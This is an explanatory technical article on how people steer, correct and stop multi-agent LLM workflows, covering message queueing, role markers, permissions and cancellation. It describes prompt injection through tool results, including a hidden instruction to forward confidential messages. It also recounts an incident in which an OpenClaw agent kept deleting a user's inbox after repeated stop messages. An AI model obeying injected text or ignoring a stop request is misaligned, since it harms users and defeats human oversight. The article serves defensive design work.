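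A queued message waits until the turn ends. If a turn lasts an hour and consists of steps like these, a message that arrives at a random moment waits an average of about two minutes with steering and half an hour with queueing.

### Telling the organiser from a web page

Text from strangers also enters the context at the step boundary. An observation can contain a hall's web page, an email or a file, and any of these could include instructions aimed at the agent. Developers call this prompt injection. Anthropic describes an email that looks like a vendor's enquiry but contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward confidential messages.

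In the BMW framework, the organiser's sentence and the hall's web page both reach the model as observations in user messages. The model might therefore obey the web page as if the organiser had written it, or mistake her correction for part of a web page and ignore it. Training a model to resist instructions in tool output guards against the first mistake, but it can make the agent more likely to ignore its own user.

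For most of its recent models, Anthropic suggests that a program relay the user's words in a system message after the tool results, so that the model fits them into its current work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 can treat a system message in that position as untrusted text and ignore it, so for those two models Anthropic tells developers to put the user's words in a user message, after the last tool result. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the two models ignore the system message.

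#### Giving the person a message of her own

Most products keep the person's words out of the tool result. GitHub's SDK and OpenClaw both add a steering message as a user message. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* likewise recommends that developers put third-party text only in tool results and keep their own instructions out of them, because the model may ignore instructions there or flag them as an attack.

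This helps if models give user messages more weight than tool results, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as different naming styles for the fields of a data file. They varied the source of each instruction and counted which one the model followed. When a user's instruction conflicted with one in a tool result, gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 69% of the replies that obeyed either, and gpt-oss-20b in 77%. The largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the user 73% of the time with reasoning off and 65% with it on.

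The user's message has an advantage, but these models followed the tool result in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. That may overstate the danger for the venue agent, because the tool in these tests returned configuration settings, which an agent can have good reason to follow. An agent has less reason to follow instructions from a hall's website. But each conflicting instruction was a single plain line, and an attacker would try harder.

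A correction's position also affects whether the agent follows it. When user messages, tool results and saved notes gave conflicting instructions in separate messages, the Qwen 3 models followed the later instruction 69–89% of the time and the Qwen 3.5 models 60–81%, but gpt-oss only 51–58%. A correction has an advantage when it arrives because it comes last, but this fades on the next pass, when a new tool result comes after it.

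The effect of order reverses within a single message. When Laddha and colleagues put two conflicting lines, a user's instruction and a saved note, into the same message, every model favoured the first line, 72–95% of the time. They didn't test a person's remark combined with tool output. If the pattern holds there, adding the organiser's sentence to the bottom of an observation puts it at a disadvantage to the web page's text, which is another reason to send her sentence separately.

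If two instructions conflict and the agent follows only one, the organiser probably wouldn't find out. In a keyword search by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.9% of replies to conflicting pairs of instructions flagged the conflict or hedged.

A user-role message also can't show which person wrote it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, found that OpenClaw marked tool output as tool output but stored messages from every group chat member in the same role as the owner's. A caterer in the organiser's group chat would therefore look to the model just like the organiser. OpenClaw limited who could use which tools elsewhere in the program, but those limits didn't change what the model read.

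#### Why the role marker isn't enough

Each message in the context carries a marker for its role, and outside text can't contain a genuine copy of that marker. A model could in principle identify the source of every passage by looking back to the last marker, but models also rely on other clues. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge where text came from more by its style than by its marker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models use both content and layout, in a mix that varies between models, and that outside text could mislead every model they tested about who was speaking.

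Edelman and colleagues trace this to training. In ordinary conversations, short instructions come from users and blocks of structured data come from tools, so a model that guesses the source of a text from its style is almost always right. It goes wrong only when text from one source resembles text from another, which rarely happens in training data. So if the organiser steers the agent by pasting in a hall's price list with one line of comment, the model might read the whole message as data.

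Developers can detect the confusion from the model's internal activations. Edelman and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read from these activations which role the model assigns to each passage. A program can compare that role with the true one and raise an alarm if the model mistakes part of a web page for the user's words. The probes separated clean conversations from manipulated ones almost perfectly. Whoever runs the model can use this method, but a developer who reaches the model only through a company's interface usually can't see the activations.

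#### Labelling the sender

A program can also state in words who is speaking. Anthropic's example of a system message relaying a user's remark opens with "The user sent the following message while you were working". For third-party text, Anthropic recommends naming the source, such as an email from an unknown sender, and enclosing the text in a structured data format so that it can't appear to end early and continue as an instruction.

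However, a label is only text, and a web page can contain the same words. Ye and colleagues found that plain statements about who wrote a passage also influence how the model classifies it, even when they are false. So labels are useful mainly for text that the program itself writes where tool output can't reach.

Tests by Laddha and colleagues suggest that the value of a label depends on the model. They sent an operator's policy either as a system-level message or as the same text with a label in a user message. When the policy came last, as a steering message would, the gpt-oss models followed the system-level version about 88% of the time and the labelled version 54–63% of the time. When the policy came first, in tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, every model did better with the labelled version. Qwen 3.5 rejects system messages in the middle of a conversation, so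 developers using it have to put the person's words in a user message.

Telling a model how instructions rank helps more when it reasons before it answers. Laddha and colleagues tagged each instruction with a priority and told the model to follow the highest. Among replies that followed any instruction, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the highest-priority one in 76% with reasoning off and 95% with it on. A program could use such a rule to put the organiser's messages above everything a tool returns. However, even with only two priority levels, no model in the study followed the higher one in 95% of all usable replies.

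#### Screening tool results

Developers can also inspect tool results before the agent reads them. Anthropic suggests passing each result to a small, cheap model that looks for instructions aimed at the agent. If it finds any, the program returns an error or a cleaned summary instead. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) describes a different test for long passages such as emails. The program gives the passage to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the program rejects the passage or asks the model to remove the part that prompted the call.

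Both methods add at least one model call per result. The tool-call test could also flag harmless text. For example, a hall's page might invite visitors to check availability through a form, which an agent looking for a venue might reasonably do.

Screening conflicts with the original BMW design. If the program puts the organiser's sentence, "The venue must have step-free access", inside the observation before screening it, the sentence would probably prompt the model to start a new search. That search is a tool call, so the filter would remove the correction as a suspected attack. Screening works only if the program delivers her message by a route that skips the filter.

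The evidence that a tool label alone protects the model is weak. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports a small study in which models graded other models' answers, presented as the output of made-up tools. One version added a warning that the text was untrusted and might contain an injection. Presenting the answers this way didn't make the grading models more robust and often made them less so. Grading answers differs from running a workflow, and the tools were fake, so the result doesn't settle the matter for agents. It does suggest developers should test the separation on their own model before relying on it.

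The program can tell that the organiser wrote the sentence because it arrived through her logged-in session, while the model can only infer this from text. The program can therefore enforce part of her correction itself. A beta feature of Anthropic's interface lets a program withdraw a tool partway through a conversation. When her message about the stairs arrives, the program could withdraw the payment tool, refuse any payment call the model has already written, and restore the tool once she has approved a hall.

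## In a team of agents, who gets the message and whose permissions apply?

The venue workflow has three agents, so when the organiser types her message about step-free access, the program has to decide which agent receives it. In the other direction, an agent can ask her something only if its instructions mention her.

In the BMW framework, who gets the message and whose permissions apply depend on how the agents work together. Crawford and colleagues describe five patterns but don't work out where a person fits into each. The table below applies their rules about which agents know of each other to a unit that includes the human proxy, so its last two columns are inferences from the design.

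| Pattern | How the agents work | Which agents can ask the person | Which agent reads an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each does its own task and talks to no other agent | None, unless the developer makes an exception for the proxy | One of those running at that moment, so the program has to choose |
| Sequential | They take turns on one task in a fixed order | None by choice, but the person gets a turn if the order includes the proxy | The agent whose turn it is |
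| Joint | Peers pass one task to whichever agent suits it | All | The agent that has the task |
| Hierarchical | A lead agent hands out work, and the others know only the lead | The lead | The agent working at that moment, which may not be the lead |
| Broadcast | The lead sends one message to all the others and collects the replies | The lead, whose broadcasts also go to the proxy | Any agent that is running |

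The joint pattern suits requests best. In the broadcast pattern, the lead waits for every reply before continuing, so a unit that includes the proxy would stop for the organiser in every round, even when the lead had no question for her.

The hierarchical pattern makes both requests to the human and interventions from the human awkward. A cost agent that works under a lead can't write @HumanProxy, because its prompt names only the lead. It has to send its question to the lead, which may pass it on or guess the answer. Crawford and colleagues send an intervention to whichever agent is executing, as an unsolicited message from the proxy. If that agent is a worker, it would get a message from a team member that its prompt doesn't mention, and the lead would learn of the correction only if the worker reported it.

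OpenClaw used to let a person correct a sub-agent (an agent started by another agent) directly. According to the May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Steer*, the person could type `/subagents steer 2` followed by an instruction. In the November version, `/steer` reaches only the run in the current session, and `/subagents` only shows what the sub-agents are doing. A correction now has to go through the parent agent, which may reword it or leave part of it out. The advantage is that the parent receives the correction. With the old command, a parent could get back work that didn't match what it had assigned, possibly with nothing in its context to explain why.

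When a person can reach several agents equally easily, the program needs a rule for choosing which one gets a message. *Scriptorium* (2026) describes a search platform for digital libraries on which several people work with several agents. A message that names an agent with an @ sign goes straight to that agent. Otherwise, a language model acting as manager reads the message and picks exactly one agent, with a confidence score. If the score is below 0.7, the platform asks the person to choose from a list of all active agents.

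This works well for "add the references", which obviously belongs to the citation agent. It would work less well for "That's too expensive", which could concern the hall or the caterer. The manager sees the message but not the work in progress, so it would have to ask which one the user meant. A remark that concerns both agents would still reach only one.

### Corrections that stop at one agent

A correction that reaches the right agent may still not reach the others, because the BMW program clears each agent's short-term memory at the end of its task. The organiser's answer about tax could be lost this way, as could anything she says without being asked.

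Suppose the cost agent is working on a hall that costs €24,000 before tax and €28,560 with tax. The organiser notices that the hall fits her budget and types "Pay the deposit from the events account".

1. The program adds her sentence to the cost agent's next observation.
2. The cost agent's job is to compute prices, so it finishes that and writes its result: the hall's name, €28,560 including tax, and a deposit of €2,400.
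3. The program deletes the cost agent's memory, including her sentence.
4. The task queue passes the result to the payment agent, which pays €2,400 from the default account.

Every component worked as designed. The organiser saw her message arrive and has no reason to think that the payment agent never read it.

Her remark about step-free access has more effect if it reaches the venue agent during the search. The agent then leaves halls with stairs off the shortlist, so later agents never receive them, even though those agents don't see her remark. Corrections carry over this way when they change the current task's result, but a correction about a later task is lost unless the agent happens to include it in its result. The shortlist also doesn't state her requirement, so if somebody else books the chosen hall, the payment agent would look for a replacement without being told to avoid stairs.

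The framework's longer-lasting store, episodic memory, doesn't solve this. When a task ends, the program saves its description, result and dependencies, and it can search these records for anything similar to a later task. The records don't include the conversation, so her sentence isn't saved. If the agent did write "pay from the events account" into its result, that creates a different risk. Developers can let the search cover earlier projects, so the instruction might turn up in next year's booking, when the events account no longer exists.

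The verifier doesn't get corrections either, since it compares the final result with the original instruction. Suppose the organiser raises the ceiling to €33,000 during the run and the agents book the hall for €32,130. The verifier would probably return false because this exceeds the original €30,000, which sends the workflow back to planning after the agents have paid a deposit.

A developer could avoid most of this by having the program copy each message from a person into the original instruction and the description of every unfinished task. Each agent would then read some remarks that don't concern it, but that is a minor problem compared with a payment from the wrong account.

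### What can continue while one agent waits

The planner lists which tasks depend on which, so when one task stops to ask a person a question, only the tasks that depend on it, directly or indirectly, have to wait.

Suppose the conference plan has grown to six tasks:

| Task | Depends on | While the cost agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Find halls | Nothing | Already complete |
| Compute costs | Find halls | Waiting for the organiser |
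| Pay the deposit | Compute costs | Can't start |
| Find caterers | Nothing | Continues |
| Draft the programme | Nothing | Continues |
| Send invitations | Pay the deposit, draft the programme | Can't start |

A question in one task might not delay the workflow. Say the programme takes 20 minutes to draft and the three tasks that lead to the deposit take 60 minutes in total. If the agent drafting the programme asks the organiser something, she can take up to 40 minutes to answer without delaying the invitations. If the cost agent asks, every minute she takes delays them by a minute.

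This assumes that the plan has the right dependencies. In the BMW framework, the planner produces them in a single model call and doesn't refine them. If the cost agent's question is a choice between a hall in Bonn and one in Cologne, the search for caterers depends on the answer, even though the plan lists it as independent. The search would continue during the wait and might find caterers in the wrong city.

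In the joint and hierarchical patterns, several agents share one task, so the pause may also leave all of them waiting for the person. Splitting the work into more independent tasks would let more of it continue, but the organiser's remarks could then get lost at more points.

### Which answer belongs to which question

When tasks run in parallel, two agents may ask the organiser questions at the same time. The cost agent asks whether the ceiling includes tax, and the catering agent asks whether to order wine. The organiser answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If the program mixes up the answers, both agents continue with the wrong one, and neither can notice the error because "yes" and "no" both make sense as answers to either question.

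LangGraph gives each pause an ID. According to LangChain, the application should resume all parallel branches with a list that pairs each ID with its answer. The interface therefore has to keep each ID attached to the question the organiser sees, because a reply typed into an ordinary chat box doesn't show which question it answers.

Eino, a framework for the Go programming language, gives each question an ID that shows where it arose. CloudWeGo's *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* gives the example `agent:A;node:graph_a;tool:tool_call_123`, which lists the agent, the step and the tool call that paused. The ID stays the same when the workflow runs again, so the framework can deliver the answer to the right place. The organiser can also use it to see that the question about wine came from the catering agent.

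She can answer one question and leave the other for later. Eino then runs both components again, and a component that has no answer yet must pause again to keep its saved state. The developer has to write the code that checks for an answer. If the catering agent lacks that check, it might carry on without her answer.

When sub-agents pause to ask a person questions, the parent agent catches each pause, adds its own state, such as which sub-agent stopped, and passes the bundle up. The framework turns the bundle into a flat list for the person. A question from a sub-agent three levels down therefore reaches the person without a model on the way deciding whether to forward it, whereas in BMW's hierarchical pattern a model makes that decision.

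### Letting an orchestrator decide

Other designs deliberately give that decision to a lead agent. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, writes a plan, the user edits or accepts it, and the Orchestrator then assigns each step to an agent. The user is one of these agents, under the name UserProxy.

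The Orchestrator chooses among agents by reading a short description of each. According to the user's description, the person can clarify the task or solve a CAPTCHA, but the Orchestrator should do its best with the other agents first. This text controls how often the system asks the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording by trying the system out, because they had no data on when to interrupt the user. A developer who wants the system to ask more often can easily edit the description, but nobody can predict the exact effect.

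The program treats whatever the user types as a message from UserProxy, so an intervention goes to the team that the Orchestrator directs. The Orchestrator can respond by drawing up a new plan for the user to approve. With this design, the message about the events account reaches the payment agent, provided that the Orchestrator includes it in that agent's instructions.

Approvals instead depend on how the developer has labelled each type of action, which a component named ActionGuard checks before an agent acts. Uploading a file is labelled as always irreversible and needs the user's approval, while scrolling is labelled as never irreversible and runs without it. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model decides whether to ask the user. Paying a deposit on a website usually means clicking a button, so a model's judgement could determine whether the organiser is asked to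 approve it.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a stricter separation. Agents can ask an orchestrator for more permissions, and it can grant the request, refuse it or refer it to a person. A separate component, the agent mesh, sits between the agents and their tools and allows, blocks or alters each call, or pauses it for human review. Both components follow a specification written in advance, which lists the actions that need a person, the agents that may request a review, and the number and permissions of any sub-agents.

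The orchestrator may itself be a language model, so Luo and Leon-Garcia don't let it change those limits. Ordinary code checks each of its decisions against the specification. For example, if the organiser has reserved decisions about deposits for herself, the orchestrator can't pay one without asking her, even if it wrongly sees no need to ask. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 50 times on each of three specifications, with a script that approved every request, so the runs tested whether the software pauses in the right places but not whether a person would decide well there.

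### Tools for steering a whole team

Many of these problems come from giving a person one text box for several agents. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which lets developers pause an AutoGen team, run it one message at a time, and send a message to one agent or to all of them.

With AGDebugger, a developer can also rewrite an old message and run the team again from that point, because the tool saves every agent's state before each message. The agent that receives the rewritten message reads it as if another agent had sent it. Yao and colleagues changed an agent's context in a similar way by editing its thoughts.

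Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. One question was how many at bats a certain baseball player had in 1977. A team of five agents consistently got both wrong. Six people first looked for the errors in the logs, which contained 71 and 90 messages. When they used AGDebugger, they made their first edit after about 10 of their 15 minutes.

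Eight other people then got a list of these errors and 30 minutes to steer one of the teams to the right answer. Two succeeded. Of the 24 edits the eight people made, 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan.

Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Two people are too few to prove much, but early edits may help because rerunning from an early message discards everything after it, leaving fewer old messages to lead the agents back to the original plan.

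Participants also needed to know how the agents worked in order to steer them. Some reasonably told the web agent to visit three websites, but it could do only one thing per instruction. The participants were recruited at Microsoft and had experience with language models. The conference organiser would know less about her agents than they knew about theirs. Participants were also often unsure whether an edit had worked, since a model can give different output on a second run even without an edit.

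The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether rewriting a message works better than sending a new one. The participants preferred rewriting, rating resets 4.9 out of 5 and new messages 4.1. However, a reset restores the agents but not the outside world. If the payment agent has already paid the deposit, going back to an earlier message would remove the payment from its history, and it might pay again.

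#### How much the person adds

Mozannar and colleagues measured how much a person contributes to Magentic-UI by having another language model play the user. On 162 GAIA tasks, the agents answered 30.3% correctly on their own. They answered 51.9% correctly when the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each task, and 42.6% when it had no such plan but ran on a stronger model than the agents did.

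With the better-informed simulated user, the team asked for help in only 10% of tasks, so answers to the agents' questions could account for at most about 10 of the 21.6 points gained. The rest must have come mainly from the user's comments on the plan before work began and from the 18% of tasks where the user supplied the final answer because the team had none. The user also gave away the answer in up to 6% of the tasks that the team completed. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer agents would probably gain less from the same help.

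Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour, with three tasks running at once. Ten of them changed the plan during a run, with mixed results, and three were disappointed that the agents didn't adopt their changes. Four wanted to correct a completed step and rerun the task from there, as AGDebugger lets developers do.

Later research suggests that seeing more of a team doesn't necessarily make it easier to steer. *ParallelPilot* (2026) presents a tool for programmers who supervise several coding agents at once. The paper reports that the 16 participants in its study finished more tickets, ran more agents and spent less effort keeping track of them, but had no more control over them. They knew when an agent needed them but not always how to steer it.

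Supervising a team is harder when the supervisor sees less, though. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a model instead of a person to supervise teams of agents that answered questions. The model saw only the goal and the messages agents sent when handing work to each other. This was harder than supervising each step of a single agent, and an untrained supervisor that intervened in a quarter of the turns lowered the team's average score. The organiser would be in a similar position if her screen showed only the result of each task.

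One practical obstacle is that few tools combine viewing and steering. *AgentGUI* (2026) notes that tools for viewing an agent's steps often can't steer it, and that tools for steering often work with only one agent program.

### Several people, one agent

So far, only the organiser has used the agents. Now suppose that she is Alice, who has permission to pay deposits, and that her colleague Bob may only use the agent to search. While the agent is working for Alice, Bob types "Just book the one by the river" in their shared group chat.

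In OpenClaw, Bob's message joins Alice's run by default. The run keeps Alice's identity and permissions, so Bob can influence actions that he has no permission to take himself. OpenClaw records that Bob wrote the message but doesn't link later actions to individual messages. If the agent pays for the hall by the river, the log contains the payment and Bob's message, and someone has to work out whether the message led to the payment.

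OpenClaw doesn't explicitly explain this default, but it probably follows from the assumption that people who share an agent trust each other. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* is for "several trusted people", and anyone who can operate an agent can make it do everything it can do. Among colleagues who trust each other, it is more useful for the agent to read Bob's correction during Alice's run than after it ends. If people shouldn't have access to each other's tools or files, OpenClaw recommends separate agents or separate installations.

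The default is reasonable for a small team but risky for a group chat, which people can join without anyone thinking about the payment tool. An administrator can set `messages.queue.allowCollaborativeSteering` to `false`, so that Bob's message normally waits and starts its own run under his permissions. If the administrator also sets `collaborativeSteeringFallback: "reject"`, the program rejects the message and shows him how to resend it. Neither setting hides Bob's words from later runs, because the conversation history stays shared. If his message waits, Alice's next run can still read "Just book the one by the river".

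An approval prompt gives better protection. Even with shared steering on, a pending question or approval stays with the person whose run it is, and Bob can't answer or cancel it. If the payment tool requires approval, Bob can get the agent to propose the booking, but only Alice can approve it.

The same question comes up when one agent messages another, as sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can do. According to Anthropic's *cross session messaging*, the receiving agent reads the message as plain text between tool calls. It can open a file mentioned in the message only if its own session's permissions allow it. A session with few permissions could therefore ask one with more to act for it, so the receiving session needs its own checks on incoming messages, which Claude Code has.

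Researchers have proposed ranking the people instead. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats each person as a separate client with a level of authority. The agent should choose the action a that solves

$$\max_{a} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{F}$$

where U_i is how well the action serves person i, w_i is the weight given to that person, and F is the set of actions that the policy allows. The policy has two firm rules. The agent may not fulfil a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority, and it may reveal a person's private information only to people whom the policy authorises. *Harness-MU* (2026) has a similar scheme in which each user has a fixed rank and the agent writes a separate reply to each.

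If Alice outranks Bob and has set a ceiling of €30,000, Bob can't raise it to €35,000. But the two rules don't cover the case in OpenClaw. Alice hasn't objected to the hall by the river, so Bob's request doesn't conflict with hers, and booking the hall reveals nothing private. The agent would also have to check whether the person who asked for a payment is allowed to make one, which it can do only if the program tracks which request led to which action.

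## Can a person stop a running agent in time?

Sometimes a person needs to stop an agent quickly rather than correct it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, couldn't stop an OpenClaw agent from her phone while it was clearing out her email inbox.

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue's agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the real inbox was so large that the software compacted the context and lost her instruction. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so testing on it couldn't have revealed the problem.

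Yue's screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm, while the agent was running one command after another, she asked it what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and a comment in one of its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted the agent. She stopped it only by killing all the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. When she wrote to the agent about it afterwards, it apologized and wrote "It won't happen again". That promise is also only text in the agent's context, so the next compaction could remove it.

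Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes the loss as "a huge chunk". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a summary marked as AI-generated, puts it at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Yue's description, that she watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox, gives no number.

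"Entire" is probably too strong. One command in the screenshot was meant to trash every email older than 15 February except those on a keep list, so even a complete run would have left some emails in place. Gmail also keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

### Why "STOP OPENCLAW" didn't stop it

Most of what a person types to an agent is text for the model, so it can stop the agent only if the model reads it and responds by stopping. Cancellation doesn't depend on the model, because the program running the agent's loop stops calling the model and ends whichever running tools it can.

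In February, OpenClaw already cancelled a run if a message consisted of `/stop` or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. The earlier list appears in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days after the incident. The whole message had to match, so the program treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary text. "STOP" alone would have matched, since the code ignored capitalization, and would probably have ended the run.

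Whether the model read an ordinary text message during a run depended on the settings. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a spin-off project's copy of OpenClaw's January documentation, gives the default as "collect", which holds messages until the run ends. Under that default, the model wouldn't have read any of Yue's four messages while it was still deleting. Her settings are unknown, so the model may instead have read them and kept deleting, and she couldn't have told which from her phone.

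OpenClaw has since changed three things that matter here:

- **More stop phrases.** In a release later that February, OpenClaw (2026) added phrases in several languages and began to accept punctuation at the end. The new list includes "stop openclaw", "stop don't do anything" and "do not do that". These match Yue's last three messages word for word, so the incident very likely prompted the change.
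- **Steering by default.** Since version 2026.4.29, released in spring, OpenClaw (2026) has steered messages into the running turn by default instead of holding them. A plea that isn't on the list now reaches the model sooner, but the model still has to act on it.
- **A check on who says stop.** Up to version 2026.2.26, people without permission to command the agent could trigger the stop phrases too, according to OSV's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security advisory. OpenClaw fixed this in the next version.

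The whole message still has to match a phrase on the list, and "Stop deleting my emails" isn't there. In the February code, even "Stop, don't do anything" would have failed, because the program removed punctuation only at the end of a message and so left the comma in. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, has gained "halt" but no longer contains "wait", so someone who types "wait" now steers the agent instead of stopping it.

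A longer list can also end runs that the user wants to continue. If the organiser types "Do not do that" because she dislikes one hall, OpenClaw ends the whole run. This seems the right choice for an agent that can delete things, since restarting a search takes only a few minutes. But adding a fifth word to her message can change its effect entirely.

OpenClaw's current documentation treats steering and stopping separately. It warns that a request to stop in ordinary language, whether steered or queued, "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". Stop commands take a separate route, which reports the actual result. They use a shortcut described in OpenClaw's *slash commands*. When an approved sender's message contains only a command, the program handles it at once, bypassing the queue and the model.

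In OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a session-wide stop cancels the queued turns before the active one, because ending the active turn first could let the next queued message start another turn. After an orderly restart, OpenClaw resumes runs that the restart interrupted, but not those that a person stopped.

People who don't want to remember any phrases can set the queue to "interrupt", which makes every new message abort the current run and start a new one. With that setting, Yue's first question, about what the agent was doing, would have aborted the run. The setting would be tiresome for the organiser, though, because each passing remark about halls would abort the search in progress.

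### How a program cancels an agent

Cancelling a run cleanly takes more than killing the process, because the agent often has to continue later from where it stopped. Alibaba's agent framework, described in *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives each agent three main functions: one replies to the user, one takes in outside information without replying, and one handles interruptions.

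The reply function is a coroutine, a Python function that can pause while it waits for something, such as a web page, and let other code run in the meantime. Python's asyncio library, which manages coroutines, can also cancel them. Suppose the venue agent is downloading a list of 40 halls, has received 12, and the organiser presses a stop button:

1. The application cancels the coroutine that is running the agent's reply.
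2. Python raises a special exception inside the coroutine at the point where it is waiting, so the loop breaks off there instead of at the next step boundary.
3. The toolkit, the part that runs the tools, keeps the 12 halls and adds a notice that the tool was interrupted. If the model was writing when she pressed the button, the agent can keep the unfinished text in its memory with a similar note.
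4. AgentScope calls `handle_interrupt`, a function whose behaviour the developer decides. It can return a quick fixed reply or call the model to write one that fits the situation.
5. When the agent next runs, the model reads the partial results and the note, and can resume the task, revise it or do something else.

Without the label, nothing would show the model that the list is incomplete, and it might recommend the cheapest of the 12 halls as if they were the full list. The framework can also start several tool calls at once, and cancelling the reply cancels all of them. Steering can't do this in OpenClaw, which never skips calls that run in parallel.

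A developer can accidentally undo the stop at the fourth step. If `handle_interrupt` passes the organiser's message to the model and lets the loop start again, the button is just a very fast way to steer the agent. That is fine for a correction, but in an emergency the function should return a fixed reply and leave the agent idle until she writes again.

Cancellation in asyncio also depends on how the tool is written. Python can raise the cancellation exception only when the coroutine pauses, so a tool that computes for a minute without pausing runs for the full minute. Code that catches every exception can suppress the cancellation, as it can suppress a pause in LangGraph. If a tool is waiting for another company's server, cancelling it ends the wait but may not stop the work on the server.

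That last case is a problem for payments. Suppose the payment agent has sent a request to pay the €2,700 deposit and the organiser cancels before the reply arrives. The agent's memory then shows an interrupted payment call, but the payment service may have taken the money. If the model assumes the interrupted payment didn't happen, it might pay again. The handler should make the agent check the payment's status before doing anything else, or the tool should send an idempotency key.

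### What a stop leaves behind

Once the loop has ended, some of the things it started may still be running, and none of what it finished comes back.

Background processes are the easiest to overlook. An agent can start a command and leave it running while it does other work. In OpenClaw, interrupting a tool that is only checking on such a command stops the checking but not the command. To end the command, OpenClaw advises asking the agent to run a kill command with the process's ID, so the person has to rely on the model when the model may be the problem. If an agent had started its deletion loop in the background, stopping the agent might not have stopped the deletions. Killing every process on the machine, as Yue did, would also have ended the loop.

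Sub-agents can also outlive the agent that started them, unless the stop command reaches them. OpenClaw's `/stop` ends the sub-agents that the run started, and its reply includes the number stopped. If the organiser expected three sub-agents and the reply mentions two, she should look for the third. In a workflow whose agents run as separate programs, perhaps on different machines, a stop that reaches only one of them leaves the rest running. For example, the payment agent might still receive a result that the cost agent finished just before the stop.

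Half-finished changes are harder to find. The venue agent may have reserved a hall without recording the reservation number, or deleted the old guest list before writing the new one. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo these changes.

The program cannot take back emails and payments that have already gone out. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, which describes an emergency stop for another agent program, lists network requests already under way among its limitations. The organiser can apologise to the hall for an enquiry and may be able to get a deposit refunded, but these are new actions that depend on somebody else agreeing.

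If she can't reach the program, she can still freeze the card it uses from her bank's app or revoke its access to her email in the account's settings. Either would also stop background processes and sub-agents from using the same access. This is crude, and the agent keeps running and hitting errors, but it works from a phone and doesn't depend on the agent's software.

### How much happens before the stop

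Cancellation removes most of the wait for the step boundary, but the person still has to notice the problem and type. If an agent carries out r irreversible actions per second and the stop takes effect D seconds after it starts, then roughly

$$n = r \times D$$

of them happen first, up to the number it had planned.

Suppose an agent mistakenly starts to permanently delete 1,000 emails, at two per second. It runs four commands, each deleting 250 emails in 125 seconds, with a 5-second model call between commands. Its owner notices after 30 seconds and takes 5 seconds to type. A cancellation takes one more second to end the running command.

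| What the owner does | When the deleting stops | Emails lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels the run | After 36 seconds | 72 |
| Sends a steering message, and the model obeys it | After 125 seconds, when the first command ends | 250 |
| Sends a message that the program queues | When the run ends | 1,000 |
| Spends three minutes on queued messages, then a minute getting to the computer | After 270 seconds | 520 |
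| Refuses an approval prompt for the first command | Before it starts | 0 |

The fourth row loosely follows Yue's afternoon, with invented rates. Cancellation is much better than the other options that let the agent start, but the owner still loses 72 emails, nearly all of them in the half minute before noticing. A faster stop button would save at most two emails, and none if the owner were at lunch.

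A developer can also use the formula to set the agent's speed. To lose at most ten emails when the delay is 36 seconds, the developer must limit the agent to one deletion every 3.6 seconds. The whole job would then take an hour instead of under nine minutes. The slowdown matters little if nobody is waiting for the cleanup, and the program can enforce the limit without involving the model.

A rate limit doesn't help with a single large action. The payment agent pays the deposit once, so the organiser has to stop it beforehand, and a stop button is useful only if something warns her. If the program announces the payment ten minutes ahead, she can stop it if she sees the announcement in time.

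Making actions reversible limits the damage more than stopping the agent faster does. If the agent moves emails to the trash instead of permanently deleting them, the 72 emails are only a nuisance to restore, and the owner has days to notice instead of seconds. This protection only holds if the agent can't empty the trash. Even then, restoring an email doesn't always undo the harm. For example, an invitation's deadline may have passed while it was in the trash.

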